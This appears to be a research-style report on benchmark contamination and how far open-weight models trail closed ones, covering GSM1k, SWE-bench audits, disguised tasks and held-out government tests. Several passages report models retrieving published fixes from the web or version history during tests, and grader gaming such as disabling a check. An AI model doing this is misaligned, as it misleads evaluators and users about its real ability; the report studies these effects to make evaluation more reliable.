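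The researchers checked in several ways how closely the new test matched GSM8k. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which the researchers thought were released too early to have been trained on GSM8k, scored about the same on both tests.

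Some newer models scored lower on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8k, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families, most of them open-weight, dropped at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6%, so its GSM8k score overstated its ability, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, which it can't have memorised.

A parallel test shows how much a score is inflated, but not why. Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k's test questions, a sign that it had seen them. This likelihood correlated with the drop in score on the parallel test, but only at 0.36. The Llemma models gave the questions a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8k items in the training data, yet their scores were hardly inflated. Another model's score was among the most inflated, although the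 model gave the questions a relatively low probability. It had been trained on synthetic data about solution steps, and the researchers suspect that this data taught it GSM8k's reasoning without including the questions. Developers can also inflate a score by training several versions of a model and releasing whichever does best on the benchmark.

### Using tasks newer than the model

Writing a matched test is expensive, so some benchmarks keep collecting new material instead. A model can't have trained on a task that appeared after its training ended. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that collects software issues and runs every model in the same simple harness.

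Testing on new tasks is less reliable for comparing old scores with new ones, because the new tasks may also be harder. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after its release. The share of that 30-point difference due to contamination is unknown, because nobody matched the two sets for difficulty. A new task can also follow an old template, and it stops guarding against contamination once later models train on it. New tasks work best for comparing models on the same set, provided that all of them finished training before the tasks were created.

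### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. It passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and the rest of the software still works. The model doesn't see the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task, and kept the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then used it as a standard measure of coding ability in release announcements.

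In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score. It had audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description never mentioned. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the model has no way of knowing, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. The audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is lower.

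The audit also makes very high scores look suspicious. A model that failed all of the roughly 82 flawed tasks and passed everything else would score about 84%. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper on testing software design, reports that the top score rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026. A score of 97% on all 500 tasks means about 15 failures, so the top model must have passed at least 67 of the flawed tasks. The score alone doesn't show whether the flaws were less serious than OpenAI thought or the model had information that the task descriptions left out.

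#### Asking a model to recite the answer

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the solutions. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task, including the fix, and had it question three other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model recorded how much task-specific information the replies contained, and another checked whether GPT-5 had revealed the answer in the strongest cases. People then reviewed the transcripts that OpenAI published.

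All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out a Django fix from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the changed code exactly. Gemini 3 Flash gave the problem, the corrected pattern and the line numbers from only the task's ID. OpenAI published these as examples and did not report how often each model did this.

Chen and colleagues measured recall rates in four other models. Human experts revealed each issue description a piece at a time and noted when a model supplied details it hadn't yet been shown. Each model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall the fix itself or details of the tests on more than 18%.

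A model that recites a benchmark solution must have been exposed to it, but it might have solved the task anyway. Failure to recite the solution is only weak evidence that the model wasn't exposed, because a model can use knowledge that it can't reproduce on request.

#### Altering the items

To test how much familiarity helped, Chen and colleagues disguised the tasks. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The software translated the model's commands back into the original names, so the bug and the tests stayed the same.

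| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash (open-weight) | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the issue made almost no difference. Models navigated a project faster when they recognised its names. One model reached the same fix in both versions of a project, but needed 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised one.

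The disguise might make code harder to work with. To check, Chen and colleagues also disguised the 110 newer SWE-rebench tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% with and without the changes. That score is only 19 solved tasks, and a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, so the check is helpful but not decisive. The disguise also removes some of the benefit of ordinary Django knowledge, which is useful to anyone who works on Django but not to someone with a private codebase.

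### Solutions found during the test

Even without contamination in training, a model's score can be inflated if it can find the solution during the test. Jain used an auditing agent to read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. In 57% of them the model had found the published fix on the web, and in 9% it had found it in the project's version history, which came with the task. Of its successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix. Jain then removed the history, blocked most of the internet and ran the tests again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a point.

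The scores fell by much less than the share of retrieved fixes, so Opus 4.8 could evidently solve most of those tasks itself. Dan and colleagues similarly found that a frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and that it still passed 237 of them with the site blocked.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tested open-weight Qwen models on SWE-bench Pro without internet access and found that the standard test files could still contain later versions of the code. It recommends removing these versions before comparing models, or else reporting the exposure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past transcripts and attributed successes in at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs to looking up newer code. They separate this from grader gaming, in which a model exploits the marking, for example by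 disabling a check. The gap between 0.1% and 63% is partly due to different models, tests and ways of counting, so a rate measured in one setup is a poor guide to the rate in another.

Qwen3.8-27B reportedly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's result suggests that looking up fixes added almost nothing to Opus 4.6's score. If Qwen looked up fixes during Alibaba's test, some of its lead came from that, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

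### When contamination changes the gap

Closed models are contaminated too, as the recall tests show. Let a and b be the scores that models A and B would get without any help from contamination, and let c_A and c_B be the points it adds. The gap in the published scores is

(a + c_A) − (b + c_B) = (a − b) + (c_A − c_B)

If contamination adds the same number of points to both scores, both are too high but the gap between them is correct. Only a difference between c_A and c_B distorts the gap, and that difference can favour either model. The same is true of solutions found during the test.

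| Comparison and change | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash over GPT 5.1, after disguising the tasks | 28.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash over GPT-5.4-mini, after disguising the tasks | 26.0 | 31.2 |
| Opus 4.8 over Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Pro, after sealing the test | 12.4 | 19.0 |
| Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, after sealing the test | 14.8 | 6.0 |

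In the DeepSeek rows, the open-weight model's lead grew when familiarity no longer helped. DeepSeek-v4-Flash explores a project much more than the GPT models do, so it may depend less on memory, however much it saw in training. The last row compares two generations of models from one company, and more than half of the apparent progress between them disappeared.

Contamination could raise the scores of weaker models, including many local ones, more than those of stronger models, even if every developer were equally careless. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the tasks without having seen them, and has memorized the answers to a share m of the rest. Its score is then p + m(1 − p). If m is 20%, a model that would score 95% gains one point and a model that would score 60% gains eight, so a true gap of 35 points shrinks to 28. This fits Zhang and colleagues' preferred explanation for why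 the frontier models of 2024 showed no drop on GSM1k, which is that they could do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the questions.

No fixed discount corrects a benchmark score for contamination. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) trained two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, on answers they could not have worked out, and compared the results on each task with those of a copy of the same model that hadn't seen the answer. Seeing the answers added 3.2 to 10.7 points. Gemma gained more than Mistral on database queries and less on Python. After rewording, the gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to a real benchmark, because each answer appeared dozens of times in the training data and the tasks were built so that guessing would score 25%.

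People who run models at home often download fine-tuned versions, which are open-weight models that somebody has trained further and republished. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) argues that this decentralised process makes accidental contamination more likely. It cites a 2024 estimate of contamination rates from 1% to 45% on six benchmarks, with some fine-tuned models among those affected. Zhang and colleagues found that many little-known models near the top of a leaderboard for open models did much worse on GSM1k. A fine-tuned version can therefore be contaminated even if the original isn't, and people may download it because of its high score.

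### Why open-weight labs keep up on public benchmarks

Lambert points to the market for training environments, which could explain why open-weight models stay close on well-known tests even without contamination. The leading American labs pay very large sums for new environments and datasets. Labs that follow closely behind, often Chinese ones, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects the Chinese labs to keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index that somebody can reproduce or mirror in an environment. He thinks this matters more now than distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's output.

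By this account, open-weight models should do best where public material is plentiful and a program can check the answers. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expects them to stay close only in coding, because GitHub supplies the data. He expects more trouble in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data is private and the work is hard to grade. This agrees with Dborin's figures, in which the lag shrank on coding and grew moderately on most other tests. Lambert supplies no prices or contracts, so the discount rests on his knowledge of the industry. He helps build the Olmo models and considers himself a strong advocate of open models.

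Lambert also presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones, since they benefit from appearing to be just behind the frontier. He mentions many complaints that Qwen 3.5 had been tuned to its benchmarks, though some of its odd behaviour may have come from faulty serving software. But he calls it naive and wrong to attribute these labs' standing to overfitting alone. Their models are far behind on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly strong on many other obscure ones. When using them, he finds them less robust, especially in long conversations, which he has to restart more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex.

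The repaired SWE-bench Pro gives his warning some support. Dan and colleagues blocked each model's access to everything outside the test except its own service, and graded its changes in a fresh copy of the project. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the 642 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 95.6%, compared with 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The models can't have got those scores by looking up solutions during the test, though memory of public code might still explain them. On the 51 hardest tasks, where scores had more room to differ, Claude Opus 5 solved 50, GPT-6 Astra 46, Kimi K3 45 and GLM-5.3 43.

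## Public tests against held-out tests

SWE-bench Pro is public, so even scores on its repaired version don't show how well Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would do on tasks their developers couldn't prepare for. In a held-out test, the evaluator keeps the items from model developers and the public. Evaluators usually call these tests private, though some developers have had access to several of the best-known ones.

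Open-weight models tend to be further behind on held-out tests than on public ones, and many people conclude that public scores flatter them. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Open-weight models trail closed ones by more on held-out tests than on public tests.
2. The two kinds of test measure comparable abilities.
3. Evaluators ran the open-weight models as well on the held-out tests as on the public ones.
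4. The closed models' developers had no earlier access to the held-out tests.

Let G_held-out and G_public be a closed model's lead over an open-weight model on each kind of test, measured on the ability scale so that easy and hard tests are comparable. The difference between them has four possible sources:

G_held-out − G_public = D + S + E + F

D is the part of the difference that arises because the tests measure different abilities. S is how much the open-weight model loses from a worse setup on the held-out tests, and E is how much the closed model gains from earlier exposure to them. F is how much more the public scores overstate the open-weight model's ability than the closed model's, whether through contamination or benchmark-targeted training. If D, S and E are all zero, the whole difference is F.

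### The larger deficit on held-out tests

*How far behind are open models?* provides the broadest evidence, using 17 benchmarks. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. For the first open-weight model to cross each threshold, they counted the months since a closed model had first crossed it and assigned that lag to the open-weight model's release date. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to cross, and each gave a lag of 4.3 months for January 2025. The analysts dropped a threshold if a model missing from the benchmark's results would probably have changed the lag. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the analysts overruled some of them, always to include a data point. About 110 data points remained.

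| Kind of test | Benchmarks | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private (8) | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | 8 to 10 months |
| Public (9) | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam | 4 to 6 months |

On both public and private tests, open models' lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The public scores are less reliable because several of the benchmarks use developers' own figures or results that anyone can submit. The method also favors closed models. The first model to cross a threshold often got a lucky score, and closed models have more chances at one because most benchmarks test more of them.

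The other main evidence comes from the US government's evaluators. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, in April. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, against 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap with GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

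| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three maths tests, average | public | 96% | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond | public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | held-out | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
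| ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 46% | not tested | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 on the maths and science tests, but 16 points behind on PortBench and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2. Held-out tests don't fully explain the difference between two months and eight, since seven of CAISI's nine tests are public. Some of the difference is probably due to selective reporting, because DeepSeek chose the tests in its own table.

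PortBench is the most important of CAISI's tests for this argument. The model has to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. CAISI runs hidden test cases on the new version and reports the percentage that pass. CAISI built the benchmark and has not published the tasks.

In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, against 81.0% for GPT-5.5. The 5.7-point difference has a standard error of about 2.7, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. That 36-point difference has a standard error of about 5, so chance can't explain it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

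### Do the tests measure the same ability?

CAISI's own results give a reason to doubt that PortBench's gap comes from inflated public scores. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, trailed GPT-5.5 by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 37 on PortBench, while DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by 7 and 34. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's larger gap on PortBench were a sign of training toward public tests, GPT-5.4 mini shouldn't show the same pattern unless OpenAI had also trained that way. A simpler explanation is that PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones more sharply than SWE-bench Verified does, because many of SWE-bench Verified's tasks have flaws that limit how far a strong model can pull ahead.

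Converting the scores to odds removes some of this effect. The table shows the ratio of each closed model's odds of success to GLM-5.2's. The figures are approximate because CAISI gives partial credit on both tests.

| Closed model | SWE-bench Verified | Odds against GLM-5.2 | PortBench | Odds against GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 1.4 times | 78.0% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 2.8 times | 80.1% | 5.6 times |
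| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 2.2 times | 60.7% | 2.2 times |

GLM-5.2 looks much worse against GPT-5.5 on the held-out test, but its standing against Opus 4.8 looks the same on both tests. Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the public test but 17 points lower on the held-out one, so the order changes even among closed models. The scores alone don't show whether Anthropic's public score for Opus 4.8 is inflated about as much as Z.ai's for GLM-5.2, or whether GPT-5.5 is unusually good at porting software.

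A single exceptional closed model can make open-weight models look far behind on other tests too. *K2-Horizon* includes a test that measures what share of a set of issues each model finds. GLM-5.3 found 51.5%, close to Claude Fable 5.1 (51.9%), Claude Opus 5.5 (53.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (54.1%), while GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%. Astra found more distinct issues (555) than six open-weight models combined (526). GLM-5.3's gap to the frontier on this test is therefore about 26 points if Astra is taken as the frontier, but 0.4 points if Fable 5.1 is.

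The type of task may matter more than whether the test is public. CTF-Archive-Diamond draws its 285 challenges from a public training site, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on it, more than on PortBench. An earlier open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, showed a similar pattern in CAISI's (2025) evaluation. It was half a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and slightly ahead on one of two maths tests, but it scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Open-weight models seem to fall behind on tasks that take many steps with tools, and held-out tests happen to contain more of those tasks than the older public ones.

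The benchmarks in the 17-test analysis differ in the same way. The public group includes multiple-choice exams and school mathematics, while the private group includes research mathematics, visual puzzles, very long stories and software tasks that take people hours. The analysts also sorted the benchmarks by subject and found the longest lag in reasoning. Because all three reasoning benchmarks are private, the analysts couldn't separate the effect of subject from the effect of secrecy, though they suspect secrecy matters more.

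A parallel test avoids this difficulty because its new items match the old ones. The best example is still GSM1k, whose 2024 results suggest that public test scores were inflated. For 2026 models, the nearest equivalent is Chen and colleagues' disguised version of SWE-bench Verified, and its result for DeepSeek-v4-Flash suggests the opposite. However, that test covers only one open-weight model, and coding benchmarks may be a special case because every developer has access to so much public code.

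### Did the open-weight models run equally well?

Evaluators test a closed model through its developer's service, but they can run an open-weight model themselves or pay another company to host it. Epoch AI, METR and the researcher behind WeirdML all avoid the Chinese developers' own services because they don't want to hand over their private questions. They use third-party hosts that agree not to keep data, but some of those hosts run the models with subtle faults that lower their scores. People who use public questions have no such reason to avoid the developer's service, so these faults probably affect private tests more. *How far behind are open models?* lists this as a possible cause of its own result.

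CAISI handled the problem more carefully. It downloaded the weights, ran them on rented servers and used the settings each developer recommended. It ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers. CAISI then checked the setup by reproducing the developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond and, for GLM-5.2, also on the AIME 2026 mathematics test.

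These checks make a gross error unlikely, but they cover only tests where the model answers a question. A fault in the handling of tool calls could leave GPQA scores unchanged and still ruin a long coding session, so the checks are little evidence that PortBench and the hacking challenges, which produced most of the gap, ran correctly. Small choices can also matter. CAISI ran its maths tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplies for such tests, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

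The closed models also had an advantage in the cyber tests. CAISI tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models can do. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on, so a subscriber who uses them for security work will get less than the scores suggest.

AISI also used third-party hosts for the open-weight models in its July cyber tests. Nobody has measured these losses on held-out tests, but nearly all the known ones hurt the open-weight models, so S is probably above zero.

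### What closed developers had already seen

Secrecy protects a test from open-weight developers better than from closed ones. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on a machine they control, so its developer never sees the questions. The developer of a closed model receives every question through its own service, unless a cloud company hosts the model separately. It could still train on them even if it has promised not to train on customers' data, though questions are less useful without their answers.

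Two of the best-known private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. ARC Prize calls its ARC-AGI test sets semi-private because some outside companies may have seen the tasks while testing their models. These two families account for four of the eight private tests in the 17-benchmark analysis. If exposure raised closed models' scores, those models crossed each threshold earlier than they would have otherwise, and the measured lag for open-weight models is too long.

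Of the remaining four, WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons come from independent evaluators who each ran every model themselves with a single setup. These three are the most reliable part of the evidence, and the WeirdML result agrees with the general finding, since open-weight models took a long time to match o1-preview there. But the analysis gives no separate lag for the three, so it is unclear how much of the 8-to-10-month lag depends on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI.

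PortBench is better protected from contamination. CAISI wrote it recently and describes it as uncontaminated. The protection isn't complete, since CAISI sent the tasks to cloud services to test the American models, but there is no evidence that any company has trained on the tasks.

### Who checks the evaluator?

Nobody outside CAISI can look for broken tasks in PortBench. OpenAI found serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro only by reading the tasks, after both had been in wide use for a long time. A flaw in a held-out test could therefore favour one group of models without anyone noticing.

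NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, recommends sharing a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest secret. Where evaluators can't share transcripts, they can describe the test configurations and how they looked for cheating. CAISI's two 2026 reports list the agent software, the token budgets and, for GLM-5.2, standard errors. They contain no sample PortBench tasks and no account of a search for cheating in the transcripts. In May, CAISI promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench.

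The most substantial criticism came from a section of *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) that Florian Brand mainly wrote. Brand argued that three tests, each with a problem, explain the huge gap in CAISI's overall score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest with item response theory. PortBench is private. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged scores differently from the public leaderboard.

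CAISI's weighting supports the claim that these tests matter a great deal. It gives each of five subjects equal weight, then splits that weight equally between the tests in the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro took only one cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, and one reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, so each counts for a fifth. PortBench is one of two software tests, so it counts for a tenth. Together the three carry half the weight, and the leading models score almost the same on most of the other tests.

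Brand's other objection is to the simple agent that CAISI uses, which gives a model a command line, a loop and a fixed budget. Models now train inside particular coding tools, and Brand thinks a fair comparison would let each one use its preferred tool and prompts. The article's example is porting an application from one programming language to another. Judging by benchmarks with simple setups, models can't do this, yet the developers of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, have moved it from Zig to Rust in a change of about a million lines. Lambert agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks the closed models' real lead is larger than Brand thinks it is.

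ollin, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, took the DeepSeek results to mean that the model is well tuned for public benchmarks and weaker on unseen tasks. But ollin also offered a less charitable reading, which is that the US government reports American models doing best on tests that only the US government can run. One detail in the comment needs correcting, since it counts CTF-Archive-Diamond as a private test and CAISI's July report lists it as public. The suspicion about motive isn't baseless, however. When NIST announced an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the release included a statement that the Department of Commerce would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI".

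CAISI had answered one version of this charge in advance. It states in its DeepSeek report that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks beforehand and didn't choose them by their results. That rules out running many tests and reporting only the unfavourable ones, which is the easiest way to produce a desired answer, but the set could still have leaned toward American models' strengths from the start. The commitment also applies to the whole suite, while the accompanying chart shows only the tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind. The nine-test table is a better guide because it includes all the tests on which the model did well.

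Brand and Lambert note that Epoch AI's index has shown a gap of 3 to 7 months since R1, shorter than CAISI's eight. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups date the gap. CAISI counts from the release of the closed model that scored about the same, while Epoch counts from the last date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly ahead. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 scored 149.7 in November, shortly before Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. An open-weight model released in late April 2026 and exactly as capable as GPT-5 would be more than eight months behind by CAISI's method and roughly five by Epoch's. In a separate comparison, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, which is close to CAISI's figure but covers a longer period.

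### Later results on Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Government evaluators have tested newer open-weight models mainly on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers one public benchmark and one private one. The public benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web code in Chrome and awards credit for each stage of a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Those models ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on none.

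The private test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack on which GLM-5.2 had stalled at step 11. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. Kimi K3 was also far behind on the public test, so these results are not evidence that secrecy caused the gap. ExploitBench is also fairly new, and developers have had little time to train for it. The assessment was preliminary, and the evaluators ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model before it released the weights.

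Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is more favourable. It uses CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios that the security company built itself. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so in the summer. That suggests a lag of around four to six months, although solving a first few scenarios on a very hard test is a low bar. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi also estimates that the overall lag is at least four months and probably six, and thinks the model's benchmark scores probably overstate its practical performance.

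The most recent result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which now leads the open-weight group. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, though neither completed AISI's hardest network. The lag was about four months if counted to Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch as a service, or five if counted to the release of its weights. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The gap has therefore narrowed since 2025 on these tests, whereas it grew in the 17-benchmark analysis.

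### How much of the difference is flattery?

The first premise, that open-weight models trail by more on most held-out tests than on public ones, is the best supported. Independent evaluators have found the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on CAISI's results alone. Three comparisons give a rough size for the extra lag. It is about four months in the 17-benchmark analysis. For GLM-5.2, it is just under three months, since the Intelligence Index matched the model to GPT-5.4 and CAISI matched it to GPT-5.2. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it is also about three months if AISI's five-month lag, counted to the release of the weights, is compared with the 64 days Raschka measured on the Progress Index.

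All three figures are probably too high as estimates of F. The tests with the longest lags demand more independent work, and the faults and exposures described above mostly favour closed models. AISI's networks cover only hacking, where Epoch AI found open-weight models further behind than they are overall. It is still reasonable to presume that a public score somewhat overstates an open-weight model's ability, by an amount that varies with the developer and the test. The evidence doesn't justify subtracting four months, or any fixed number of points, from every open-weight result.

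The models in these studies are also far too large to run on a home computer. No evaluator has run Qwen3.8-27B on PortBench or on AISI's networks. The closest evidence is from GPT-5.4 mini, which nearly matched GPT-5.5 on several public tests but scored about half as high on PortBench. If small open-weight models behave the same way, a local model's good result on a science quiz would be very weak evidence that it could port a program, and the reason would be its size more than any dishonesty by its developer.

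## Prompts, harnesses and budgets

Two testers running the same model weights can publish scores several points apart. CAISI notes under its GLM-5.2 results that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because its system prompt, harness and token budget differ from theirs. Its scores are lower even though it gives partial credit for every test that a model's code passes, which should produce higher averages than the usual rule of counting only fully solved tasks. A restrictive setup can also lower one model's score more than another's, and that difference then looks like a gap in ability.

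### Prompts and answer extraction

In a question-and-answer test, the tester chooses the wording of the instructions, the format of the question, the worked examples and the rule for finding the answer in the model's output. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of format by keeping the words and examples fixed and varying details such as capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after a label like "Passage", and the numbering of the options. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten plausible formats at random and recorded the difference between the best and worst accuracy.

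The median difference between prompt formats was 7.5 points for the open-weight Llama 2 and Falcon models, and the largest was 76. Larger models, more worked examples and extra training in following instructions didn't remove the effect. GPT-3.5, a closed model, had a median difference of 6.4 points across 320 formats.

Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the choice of format could change which model scored higher. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least 2 points in one format, it trailed by at least 2 points in another about 14% of the time.

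Scores also depend on the rule for reading the model's answer. Sclar and colleagues mainly used the option to which the model gave the highest probability. When they checked instead whether the output began with the right answer, prompt format affected scores even more. Under that rule, a model that writes "The answer is B" fails even when B is correct.

Current models seem to cope better with rewording, at least in coding. When Chen and colleagues reworded the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, scores hardly changed. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Mahmud and colleagues in which the model that best withstood harmless rewrites of a task depended on the harness.

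Instructions about answer format still matter a great deal. For its maths tests, CAISI used a Z.ai prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, each on its own line. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, 95.5% and 97.8% on the three tests, about level with the closed models. A 5% drop would have put it behind all four other models in CAISI's table on every test, if their scores had stayed the same. Some of the gain may come from putting the exact answer on its own line, which makes it easier for the grader to find.

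The harness's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AssistantBench, a test of research on the web. The benchmark tells the model to return an empty answer if it can't find the information, but the harness told it to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

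### Where the agent loop loses points

Liu and Han studied three coding harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Their runs and several related experiments show how much each part of an agent's loop matters.

The instructions and tool definitions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, and the harness resends them with every request. They use a small part of a frontier model's context window, but on a home computer with only enough memory for a 20,480-token window, Claude Code's instructions would fill four fifths of it before the model reads the task.

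Removing tools from a harness can have little effect on a strong model's score. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another. Each time, Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual total on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Mismatched software can still lower scores. Dan and colleagues lost 13 attempts because two harnesses ran a different copy of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript, than the grader did.

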